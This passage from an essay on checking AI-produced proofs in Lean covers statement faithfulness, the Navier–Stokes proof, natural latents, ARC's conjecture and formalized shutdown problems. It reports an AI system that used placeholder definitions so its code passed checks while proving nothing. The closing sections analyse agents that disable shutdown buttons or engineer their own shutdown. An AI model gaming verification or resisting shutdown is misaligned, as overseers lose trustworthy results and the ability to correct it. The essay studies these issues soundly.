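Another case concerned Problem 1196, which gives an upper bound for an infinite sum. Lean assigns the value 0 to a divergent sum, so the formal bound was trivially true for such sums. The agents added convergence as a hypothesis. Putting it in the conclusion would have been closer to the question, since a bound on a sum implies that the sum converges. The choice is harmless here only because Erdős proved in 1935 that sums of this kind always converge.

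The system failed on a harder paper, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture limits how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart, and the disproof uses deep algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The rules allowed unfinished proofs marked with `sorry` but no new axioms. The system modeled a number field, a central object in the argument, as a dummy record and completed the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled and passed all automatic checks but proved nothing about number fields.

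Later steps had to build an actual arrangement of points in the plane, but the dummy record couldn't supply the numbers for it, so the run stalled and the system never reached its target.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a limit on what the system can do when the library lacks the prerequisites. It also shows why a fixed target is useful. The unit-distance conjecture is about points and distances, which Mathlib defines, so a fake number field could not complete the proof. If the target theorem had been about number fields, and the system had written the definition, the fake one might have been enough to complete the proof.

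An earlier version of the system failed in a related way. Its repair agent couldn't see the original paper, and when a lemma was stuck, it invented definitions that weren't in the paper. After twelve days and about eight restarts, the system had written 12,910 lines of Lean and proved none of its four targets. Once the repair agent could read the paper, and the proving agents could no longer give up on a lemma just for being long, the system proved all four in about three days.

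### What the code in OpenAI's release states

Most of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 are much harder to check than textbook exercises. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

About 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives his impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete and included what it had. The paper on Lech's conjecture fits that impression. The conjecture compares the multiplicities of two rings, where multiplicity measures how singular a ring is. The paper claims a proof with no restriction on dimension or characteristic, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

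The file for that corollary is in a folder of Comparator challenges, so Comparator can give its full guarantee for the Lech paper, including the corollary. The Lean statement may express the corollary perfectly, so this is not a misformalization in the usual sense.

The count also doesn't show whether the other 250 or so statements are faithful. Buzzard writes that a Lean expert can usually compare a statement with the paper quite easily, and that he has no reason to expect failures. But he says that for many of the papers, nobody had yet made this comparison systematically. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

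Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the essay in Proofs and Prompts, objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority. He borrows an account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who doubts it until forced to agree. Lean fills the skeptic's role very well for proofs, but it doesn't check whether a definition captures the intended meaning. When one company's system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, an outside reader therefore has to check the definitions and the statement.

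### When definitions run to thousands of lines

For most theorems, that reader has a few dozen lines to read, but for the classification of finite simple groups there are far more. Axiom's formal statement is in a library called Tau Ceti, and Xena reports that the statement's file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files, including the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions mentioned earlier.

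Buzzard's remark that the proof is the strongest evidence for the statement is right about one kind of error, the omission of a group. The classification, in its usual form, is the theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list of several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. If the library's definition of the Monster, the largest of the 26, actually described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. Unless another entry happened to cover it, the formal statement would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The proof is therefore a more thorough check for missing groups than any reader could make.

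The proof is much weaker evidence that the list isn't too generous. If the definition of one family were loose enough to admit every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but almost empty. One extra group on the list would weaken the theorem less, but it wouldn't prevent a proof either. A system that can edit the definitions while it looks for a proof could make its task easier by loosening one of them.

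Test statements could close much of this gap. For each exceptional group, someone could prove that the defined group is simple and has the known number of elements, about 8 × 10⁵³ for the Monster. The infinite families would need similar tests. The proofs might be long, but a machine could write them, and people would only need to read the short test statements.

The proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs even more definitions, over 10,000 lines, and there is no proof to provide evidence that they are correct. The conjecture says, roughly, that certain classes that describe the shape of a geometric object all come from smaller pieces defined by polynomials. One of the missing definitions is the cycle class map, which assigns a class to each piece. The formal statement would be trivially false if a faulty version of this map sent every piece to 0, and trivially true if a faulty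 definition of the classes in question admitted only 0. Formal proofs of the cases mathematicians have already proved would be good tests of the definitions, but they would need a lot of the same missing theory.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has caused the most public argument about what a Lean certificate covers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in finite time. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

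The formal statement is the least controversial part because OpenAI took it from Formal Conjectures, so the system that wrote the proof did not also choose the final theorem. The system wrote thousands of intermediate definitions and lemmas, but an error in them could not have made the theorem easier, for the same reason that the dummy number field did not make the unit-distance problem easier.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof isn't a translation of the written one and so doesn't show that the written one is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim to have found an error in the paper.

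The polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. In a small example, they gave a chatbot a wrong proof of this fact and asked for it in Lean. The proof used the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof using the right factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

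They then compare two steps of the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is an estimate for undoing a derivative. Let *F* be a smooth periodic function of two variables with average 0, and let *N* be the derivative in a particular direction. To bound *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F*, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The Lean version uses *m* + 5, so its result is weaker.

The written estimate is easy to check by hand. A periodic function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers:

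1. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4).
2. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by |*k*|^*m*.
3. Undoing *N* multiplies it by at most about |*k*|, according to an earlier bound in the paper.
4. The result is at most about |*k*|⁻³, and in two dimensions these terms have a finite sum.

Starting from *m* + 5 derivatives gives |*k*|⁻⁴, whose sum is also finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs, which is always available because *F* is smooth. So the mismatch is real, but it does not point to an error in the paper.

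The second step is part of a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. It bounds an integral involving the pressure difference between them. The paper's bound depends on the size of the velocity difference within a large region, and the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact and an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues describe the two bounds as hard to compare.

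Their general explanation is convincing. If success means only that Lean accepts a proof of the target, an AI translator will replace any gap or awkward step with something that works. A flawed written argument would then become a correct Lean proof of the same theorem, and nobody would be told about the mistake.

But they go too far when they write that the process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. In both examples, the Lean proof has a recognizable counterpart to the written step, in the same place and with the same purpose. A formal proof that follows a paper this closely is some evidence that the paper's plan works, even if it doesn't certify each line. It would be more worrying if formalizing the proof had required abandoning a whole section. They suspect there are more mismatches, both here and in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids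 without friction, but they have not examined the Euler case in detail.

Press coverage has blurred the difference between the Lean proof and the written paper. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is true of the Lean proof and of the theorem, but the paper that mathematicians will read and learn from still needs a referee.

### An outside force

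The other argument is about the question itself. Charles Fefferman's official problem description from 2000 gives four statements, and proving any one of them settles the prize problem. Statements A and B say that a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats (B). Statements C and D, which OpenAI proved, say that some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth outside force.

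A and C are compatible, although they look like opposite answers. Flows could always stay smooth without an external force even if a carefully designed force can make one lose its smoothness. A proof of C therefore doesn't settle what happens without a force, which is the question most specialists had in mind.

Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the mathematician Luis Silvestre considered the prize problem settled, but not the most important question about the equations. On September 17, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the outside force it uses. Diego Córdoba, who had developed this approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended it by arguing that all known fluids are under some outside force. Critics replied that the force in OpenAI's proof is nothing like one that could occur in nature.

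Howlett gives the model too much credit in writing that it, in a sense, found and exploited a loophole. Statement C had been in the official description for 26 years, and OpenAI assigned C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others. Human mathematicians were already taking the same approach. On the eve of OpenAI's announcement, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) discussed new work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that used a smooth force to make a solution of the Euler equations break down. OpenAI also mentioned the force in its announcement and named the statements it had proved.

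The Lean statement was faithful to the official problem, but the official problem was broader than the question many experts cared about. A better translation into Lean or a stricter comparison with Fefferman's text would not have helped. Only someone who knew the field could have said that option C was the less interesting one.

The disagreement about the force lost much of its importance on November 20, when Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a flow can break down with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, and the proof has a version that a computer can check. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks results by how well people have digested them, and puts this one second. It puts first a proof of the same kind for the Euler equations by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, who have written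 it up for human readers as well as in Lean.

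## Alignment conjectures that have been given formal statements

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, seldom state conjectures precisely enough for a prover to attempt. One exception is John Wentworth and David Lorell's conjecture about "natural latents", which has had a Lean proof since August 2026.

### What a natural latent is

Wentworth and Lorell want to show that different observers of the same world will arrive at some of the same concepts. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two batches of 500 rolls of one die with an unknown bias. The bias is a latent, an unobserved variable that helps explain what people observe. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about *Y* from seeing *X*, and either batch alone gives nearly as good an estimate of the bias as both together. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with these two properties natural.

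Few latents have the properties exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. I(*A*; *B* | *C*) is the information that *A* gives about *B* to somebody who already knows *C*, and H(*A* | *C*) is that person's remaining uncertainty about *A*. A latent Λ has three errors:

- I(*X*; *Y* | Λ), the mediation error, is what *X* still reveals about *Y* to somebody who knows Λ.
- I(Λ; *Y* | *X*), a redundancy error, is what *Y* adds about Λ for somebody who has seen *X*.
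- I(Λ; *X* | *Y*) is the same with *X* and *Y* exchanged.

If all three errors are small, Λ is an approximate stochastic natural latent. The deterministic version uses H(Λ | *X*) and H(Λ | *Y*) as the redundancy errors, which is stricter because either observation alone must nearly determine Λ.

For example, let *X* be two fair coin flips (*a*, *b*) and let *Y* be (*a*, *c*), so they share only *a*. With Λ = *a*, every error is zero under both definitions. If Λ is *a* together with an unrelated flip *d*, the stochastic errors are still zero, but H(Λ | *X*) is one bit because *X* contains no information about *d*.

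The bias of a die is a harder case. If the die is rolled in two batches, either batch alone determines the first digits of the bias but not the later ones. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine, but the rounded value no longer explains everything the two batches have in common.

Theorems are much cleaner with deterministic latents. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell attribute an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout an earlier paper of theirs to stochastic latents. Switching to deterministic latents would have made their results less general, unless every stochastic latent has a deterministic counterpart that is about as good. They conjectured that it does, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

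### From "comparable" to an inequality

The informal conjecture was that if a stochastic natural latent exists to within some error, a deterministic one exists to within a comparable error. The Lean theorem replaces "comparable" with a constant. There is a number *C* such that, for any joint distribution of *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, some function Γ of *X* and *Y* satisfies

I(*X*; *Y* | Γ) + H(Γ | *X*) + H(Γ | *Y*) ≤ *C* · [I(*X*; *Y* | Λ) + I(Λ; *Y* | *X*) + I(Λ; *X* | *Y*)]

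for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one.

*C* must be fixed before the distribution, because the theorem would be nearly trivial if *C* could depend on the distribution. Whenever the smallest possible stochastic error is above zero, *C* could be the ratio of the two errors. When it is zero, the values of *X* and *Y* fall into separate blocks, *X* and *Y* are independent within each block, and the block label is a perfect deterministic latent. Swapping the two quantifiers, the mistake in the first version of Erdős Problem 944, would therefore have made a hard problem easy.

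The formal statement also adds up the errors, whereas the bounty asked for a bound on each error separately. If every stochastic error is at most ε, every deterministic error should be at most roughly ε, with 2ε or 3ε also acceptable. A constant exists for one version exactly when it exists for the other. If every stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so the theorem bounds each deterministic error by 3*C*ε. But the best constants may differ. For totals, numerical searches with two-valued variables found ratios of about 1.8. For the largest error, a search found distributions where every deterministic latent tested was more than five times worse than a stochastic one.

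A third version is false. After the Lean proof appeared, one contributor said that they would prefer a result in which Γ's mediation error is no larger than Λ's, with a constant bounding only the redundancy errors. Another reader posted a counterexample to this "exact-cap" version from Claude Opus 5:

1. Let *X* be a fair coin flip, and let *Y* be a copy of *X* that is wrong 10% of the time. *X* and *Y* then share 0.531 bits, and somebody who sees only one of them is uncertain about the other by 0.469 bits.
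2. Let Λ reveal *X* with probability 1% and otherwise reveal nothing. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 1% of 0.469 bits.
3. A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly over the cap.
4. Any other Γ has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits in total, 100 times those of Λ.

Making Λ reveal *X* even more rarely makes the ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant bounds it. The example does not refute the version with totals, because that version allows the constant Γ, whose total error of 0.531 bits is barely above Λ's 0.530. The contributor agreed that the exact-cap version was false and began looking for a weaker one. A formalizer who had read "comparable" as "no worse at mediation" would have disproved that version of the conjecture but left the real question open.

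### A failed proof and a successful one

Wentworth and Lorell first announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed their own bounty. It was an ordinary written proof. They expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject. *Natural Latents*, which came out a few weeks later, treated it as established.

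Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they worked through the proof for practice and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. One step was supposed to increase the error by at most a small multiple, but in some cases the increase could be unbounded.

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture. Two simple latents are always available, a constant and a copy of one of the variables. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between *X* and *Y*. A copy of *X* has only one nonzero error, H(*X* | *Y*). One of these is often close to the best deterministic latent, but a commenter described a case where none of them is. If *X* and *Y* are long strings of random bits that agree in the first half and are independent in the second, the shared half is a perfect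 latent, while a constant, a copy of *X* and a copy of *Y* all have large errors. Harwood and Gillen didn't find a proof, but they suggested that an automated prover might find one "in the next year or two".

The conjecture took seven months to prove. Lorell spent about a month having language models formalize and prove it in Lean, and released the result on August 11, 2026. Lorell had not studied the proof's internals closely and declined to write it up in prose, saying it was too ugly to show anyone. The constant was initially 1771. Claude Fable reduced it to 698, and later revisions reduced it to 517, then 96, and finally below 7.

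### Who checked the Lean statement

One reader worried that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. Another reader checked the main statement and the definitions it depends on and thought they were right. A third person used several AI models to search for exploits and mismatches.

The best evidence that the Lean statement matches the published definitions came from a person who had written their own Lean version of the conjecture, without AI, before Lorell's release. That version could be derived from Lorell's files with a little connecting code, and the result passed Comparator. Two people working separately are unlikely to make the same translation error, so the statement very probably does match. But both started from the published definitions, so their agreement is not evidence that natural latents capture what people mean by a shared concept.

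The revision with the constant 698 had a smaller problem. An AI review confirmed that the code compiled, contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that 698 appeared in a separate theorem, while the main theorems that other projects would import still had 1771. Anyone citing "the main theorem, with constant 698" would have been wrong, although Lean had checked the theorems with both constants.

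### What the constant is worth

The bounty required a bound that shrinks to zero as the stochastic error does, and a bound with any constant factor *C* meets that requirement. In practice, a large factor makes the bound very weak. If *X* and *Y* each have two possible values, they share at most one bit, so the constant latent has a total error of at most one bit. The theorem with *C* = 1771 improves on this only if the stochastic error is below about 0.0006 bits. With *C* = 7 the threshold is about 0.14 bits, which some real data might meet.

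Lorell had expected the true value to be around 2, and hoped for a proof with a constant between 2 and 5. Another contributor's lower bound of 1.948 shows that the true value can't be much smaller than 2, and that the ratio of 1.82 from Harwood and Gillen's searches was not the worst case. The latest bound is better than the 9 that Wentworth and Lorell thought they had in 2025. It seems fair to call the latest bound "comparable" and to say that the proof answers their question.

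They also wanted to understand why the conjecture is true. Lorell expects the proof of a nearly tight bound to be informative, whereas a proof of a bound of 500, when the true constant is 2, would probably rely on mechanisms that explain little. Why the conjecture is true may remain an open question even after somebody finds the exact constant.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be some explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

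The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain why trained neural networks perform so much better than random ones, and it believes such explanations exist because it accepts Gowers's principle. Other researchers had different intuitions about the principle, and an informal claim is hard to argue about, so ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a mathematical statement.

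The statement concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two inputs to the same output. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. The coincidence, *P*(*C*), is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, the verifier, which receives the circuit *C* and an advice string π, such that:

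- for every *C* with the property *P*(*C*), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of *C* for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

If we treat a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all the 3*n*-bit strings, *P*(*C*) would be an outrageous coincidence. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We would therefore expect 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is roughly *e*^−1024, or 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have the property, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The advice string is supposed to point out a reason of this kind.

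### The versions ARC rejected

ARC reached this statement after discarding several others.

| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| A graph has far more triangles than chance would predict | True, but for an uninteresting reason |
| A circuit with one output bit always outputs 1 | A verifier can succeed without any advice, and the property is common |
| A circuit from 2*n* bits to *n* bits never outputs all zeros | Ordinary random circuits still don't behave like random functions |
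| The final version, with 100% in place of 99% | Equivalent to NP = coNP |

In the second version, a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit also compute a constant function, so it is no coincidence when they always output 1. Sampling doesn't work in the third version, because an all-zeros output may be too rare to find. Reversible circuits also appear to avoid the constant-function problem.

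NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the same for "no". Most experts, including ARC's researchers, believe that the two classes differ. Deciding whether a circuit has the property *P*(*C*) is at least as hard as any problem in coNP, so if a verifier never made a mistake, the classes would be equal. The 99% requirement allows some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, the chance that it has the property is about 1/*e*, or 37%. A verifier may have to accept all such circuits, including those that lack the property, but the requirement permits this because they are rare.

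*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised as close to 100% as desired. ARC's Jacob Hilton found this plausible if the computation the verifier needs grows exponentially as the permitted error rate falls. If it grew much more slowly, the error rate could be set below one divided by the number of circuits of a given size, so the verifier would never be wrong, which would again imply NP = coNP.

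### How a formalizer could go wrong

Somebody writing ARC's conjecture in Lean would have to settle several details, and at least two of them could make it trivial.

The choice of gates can make the conjecture easy to prove. To explain reversibility, ARC gives the example of the Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1. A commenter noticed that circuits made only of Toffoli gates always turn all zeros into all zeros, so none of them has the property *P*(*C*). If the random circuits were of this kind, a verifier could run *C* once on the all-zeros input and accept if the output didn't end in *n* zeros. It would accept every circuit with the property and reject every random one, which would prove the conjecture. ARC avoids this by choosing each gate at random from all 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

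The 99% condition in ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is also ambiguous. The conjecture says that a polynomial-time verifier can accept every circuit with a certain property, given suitable short advice, while rejecting 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Read literally, the 99% is a share of all random circuits, including those with the property, which the verifier has to accept. If 2% of random circuits had the property, the two conditions would contradict each other and the conjecture would be false, whether or not the property always has an explanation. The version with 100% in place of 99% is false on the literal reading, because the circuit that flips every bit has the property and can come up at random. That version is equivalent to NP = coNP only if the second condition is limited to circuits without the property. When a reader asked which reading was meant, Hilton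 replied that the two agree if almost no random circuits have the property, which ARC thinks very likely. If that turned out to be wrong, ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

The published argument that the problem is coNP-hard also contains a slip. It converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one that has the property exactly when no input makes the original circuit output 1. The published condition is instead that the original is "satisfiable", meaning that some input makes it output 1. The problem is still coNP-hard, and the conjecture doesn't depend on the misstated condition, but formalizing it word for word would produce a false lemma.

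### What a proof of ARC's conjecture would mean

No proof or refutation is known. ARC's probability estimate assumes that deep random reversible circuits look like random permutations to any efficient test. Even this assumption "still remains wide open", according to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026). The assumption is also due to Gowers, and proving it would show that P ≠ NP.

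The Alignment Research Center suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If NP equaled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist, and the conjecture would hold as long as the property is rare. A refutation would therefore have to show either that the property is common or that NP and coNP differ. Showing that they differ would also settle P versus NP.

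A quick proof or disproof from a prover would therefore strongly suggest that the statement was flawed. ARC's researchers expect that the more likely accident is a proof "for unsatisfying reasons", such as a clever sampling method that needs no explanation of the circuit. Such a proof would not answer ARC's question about explanations, and the researchers say they would then revise the conjecture.

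Even a satisfying proof would leave a gap between the conjecture and neural networks. One commenter urged ARC to show that the conjecture implies the result ARC wants, and sketched a version about transformers, the networks used in most language models. ARC's statement is a test of the general principle, and its researchers say that a genuine refutation might lead them to change research direction.

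### Valid proofs in moral philosophy

An informal trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, did not use Lean. Its author thought AI might be useful for impossibility proofs in philosophy, which show that several attractive principles can't all be true. In three sessions, each with different guidance, the author asked Claude for a new one. The author checked the proofs quickly and found no errors, but was unimpressed by the results.

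One proof showed that five reasonable-looking axioms for an aligned AI agent are inconsistent. The author judged it a trivial special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can always respect both unanimous preferences and a small sphere of personal liberty. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd person have one copy of a scandalous book:

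1. The prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it than let the lewd person do so. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody do so.
2. Whether the prude reads it or nobody does is the prude's own business, so "nobody" beats "the prude".
3. Whether the lewd person reads it or nobody does is the lewd person's business, so "the lewd person" beats "nobody".
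4. Both of them prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so "the prude" beats "the lewd person".

Each option loses to another, so no choice satisfies both principles. An AI that chooses on people's behalf makes a social choice, so Sen's theorem already covers it. Calling the chooser an aligned agent doesn't extend the theorem, and neither does adding axioms that the contradiction doesn't need.

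Another proof concluded that any moral view that gives weight to both total welfare and the most severe individual complaints either ranks outcomes inconsistently or reduces to a single scale. But the conclusion followed from Claude's definition of minimizing complaints alone, and the part about welfare was irrelevant. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt views that understand complaints in some other sense. A commenter noticed that the axioms also relied on two populations differing "by at most some fixed bounded amount", a condition that any two populations meet unless the amount is specified in advance.

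The remaining proof was for the claim that uncertainty between moral theories does not avoid a known impossibility theorem in population ethics about comparing populations of different sizes. The same commenter pointed out that the proof introduced an axiom called Agreement but never used it. If the view resulting from the uncertainty still ranks all populations in order, the known theorem applies to it directly.

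Formalizing these proofs in Lean would have helped a little, since Lean can warn about an unused hypothesis, but it would not have made them informative. Contradictory hypotheses are a defect in a benchmark problem, but they are what an impossibility theorem is meant to establish. Such a theorem's value depends on whether people find each axiom compelling, whether the definitions match what they care about, and whether anybody already knew of the conflict. Claude recognized without being asked that the complaints proof depended on its definition and that the proof about AI agents was a case of Sen's theorem. The sessions were a quick first attempt, and better prompting or a newer model might well produce something more interesting.

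### No alignment counterpart to the Erdős cases

Alignment has no published case like Erdős Problem 728, where a machine proof appeared to settle an open conjecture and people then had to work out whether it had answered the intended question. The closest is an extension of the natural latent theorem to more than two observables. A contributor produced a Lean proof, mostly with GPT-5.6, read the formal statements and definitions, and was happy with them, but then realized that the theorem was about the wrong kind of latent. The intended kind can be determined from any single observable, while the kind the proof covered may require all the observables but one. The two kinds are the same when there are only two observables, so the original theorem could not have revealed the difference.

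The contributor announced the mistake and soon had Lean proofs for both kinds. Someone who knew the subject well had read the formal statement and wrongly approved it, and no tool had detected the error.

The lack of bigger failures is weak evidence that alignment conjectures are safe from them, because only one conjecture described here, the one about natural latents, was open, had a formal statement and then got a machine proof. It was also unusually well suited to the process, because its authors had already defined every term in information-theoretic terms and offered money for a specific inequality.

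## Why loosely worded alignment conjectures are more exposed

Few claims in alignment theory are as precise as the natural latent conjecture. Researchers more often argue about whether an agent is corrigible (that is, whether it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off) or whether a trained system "optimizes" for something. Such claims are easier to misformalize than claims in number theory, and the errors are harder to notice.

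### Words without agreed definitions

Anyone formalizing the Goldbach conjecture can use Mathlib's definition of a prime, and no mathematician will object. No definition of "agent" is as widely accepted. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement back to the term's early days. Most early definitions included autonomy and goal-directed behavior, but some added mobility, rationality, benevolence or veracity (never knowingly communicating false information).

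The choice of definition can settle a conjecture before anybody tries to prove it. Suppose the question is whether a sufficiently capable agent would ever lie to people. If the formal definition of an agent requires it to tell the truth, the answer is no and the proof takes one line.

"Goal" is no more precise. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any system that produces outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill, and a thermostat stuck at 20° can have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°.

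Loose wording makes it easy to state an empty theorem by accident. For example, a natural way to formalize the claim that every capable AI system pursues some goal is to say that for every policy (a rule for choosing actions) there is a reward function that the policy maximizes. A prover can choose the reward function that is always 0, which every policy maximizes because every policy scores 0. Excluding constant rewards doesn't help much, because the prover can instead choose a function that gives a reward of 1 only when the system does what its policy would do.

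Abel and colleagues conclude that a further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, for example how useful it is to explain the system's behavior in terms of a goal. They consider the choice of principle arbitrary. A formalizer still has to choose one, and the informal claim gives no guidance.

### An invented conjecture about shutdown

The following conjecture is invented for illustration, but it resembles claims that people make:

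*For any goal, there is an agent that pursues it and does not resist shutdown.*

A conjecture that an agent won't resist shutdown may not specify the agent's environment. A prover that is free to choose the environment can pick one where nothing the agent does affects the shutdown button. Even an agent that pursues its goal single-mindedly won't resist shutdown there, because it can't. The formal statement is then true, but its proof contains nothing about corrigibility.

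If the claim has to hold in every environment, one counterexample refutes it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still running at the end and 0 otherwise. People will shut it down with probability 1/2 unless it disables the shutdown button, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

- Leaving the button alone is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5.
- Disabling it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

An agent that pursues this goal disables the button, so the formal statement is false. Lean would accept the proof of one version and the disproof of the other, and someone writing a careless press release could announce either that safe shutdown is always possible or that it isn't.

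Even if the conjecture specified which environments count, "pursues" would still be ambiguous. The counterexample assumes that the agent maximizes the given goal and nothing else. Suppose the designer may also give the agent a reward *c* for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 + 0.5*c*, which is at least 0.9 when *c* is 0.8 or more. With *c* = 0.9, the agent leaves the button alone.

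But no fixed *c* works in every environment. If staying on is worth 10 and *c* = 0.9, leaving the button alone is worth 5.45 and disabling it is worth 9.9. So the answer also depends on the order of quantifiers, meaning whether the designer chooses *c* before or after learning the environment. The same kind of detail spoiled the first formal version of Erdős Problem 944.

### Ruling out the empty solutions

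The button example is a special case of a theorem that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that introduced the term. Under the theorem, an agent will give up some reward to avoid shutdown if its reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause shutdown if that reward is too high. For the numbers above, their formula gives the same lower threshold, 0.8.

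They also list five requirements for the agent's utility function, the function that scores outcomes. It must make the agent want to shut down when somebody presses the button, and must not make it want to prevent the press. The other three exclude solutions that satisfy the invented conjecture cheaply:

| Empty solution | Requirement that excludes it |
|---|---|
| The agent never does anything | Apart from shutdown, it must maximize its ordinary goal |
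| The agent presses its own button | It must have no incentive to cause the press |
| The agent shuts down but leaves a helper program running | It may build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands |
| The agent would resist but has no means to | None of the five |

Soares and colleagues reject the last of these in their introduction, calling it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". But the five requirements are about incentives, and an agent that can't affect the button has no incentive to try. Someone who copied only the numbered list into Lean would still allow the trick with the freely chosen environment.

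Soares and colleagues' own partial solution shows how a correct theorem can fall short of the requirement it seems to capture. The solution compensates the agent for being shut down, so that it expects to do as well as if nobody had pressed the button. They proved that such an agent always chooses the action with the best expected result in the case where nobody presses the button. In the example above, the agent leaves the button alone, because doing so is worth 1 in that case and disabling the button is worth 0.9.

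The agent then faces a coin toss. It gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected result in the unpressed case is 10, and the compensation for shutdown rises to 10 to match. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails. This violates the requirement that it not cause the button to be pressed, and checking the theorem in Lean would not have revealed the problem.

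The requirements are not settled either. The paper describes a tension between maximizing the ordinary goal and making sure that new agents obey shutdown commands, because it is unclear how much effort the agent should spend on the latter. It also describes "shut down" as hard to define for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all the machinery at once might injure people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about new agents. It also discusses later proposals that add to the list, such as requiring the agent to keep people well enough informed to know when to ask for a shutdown.

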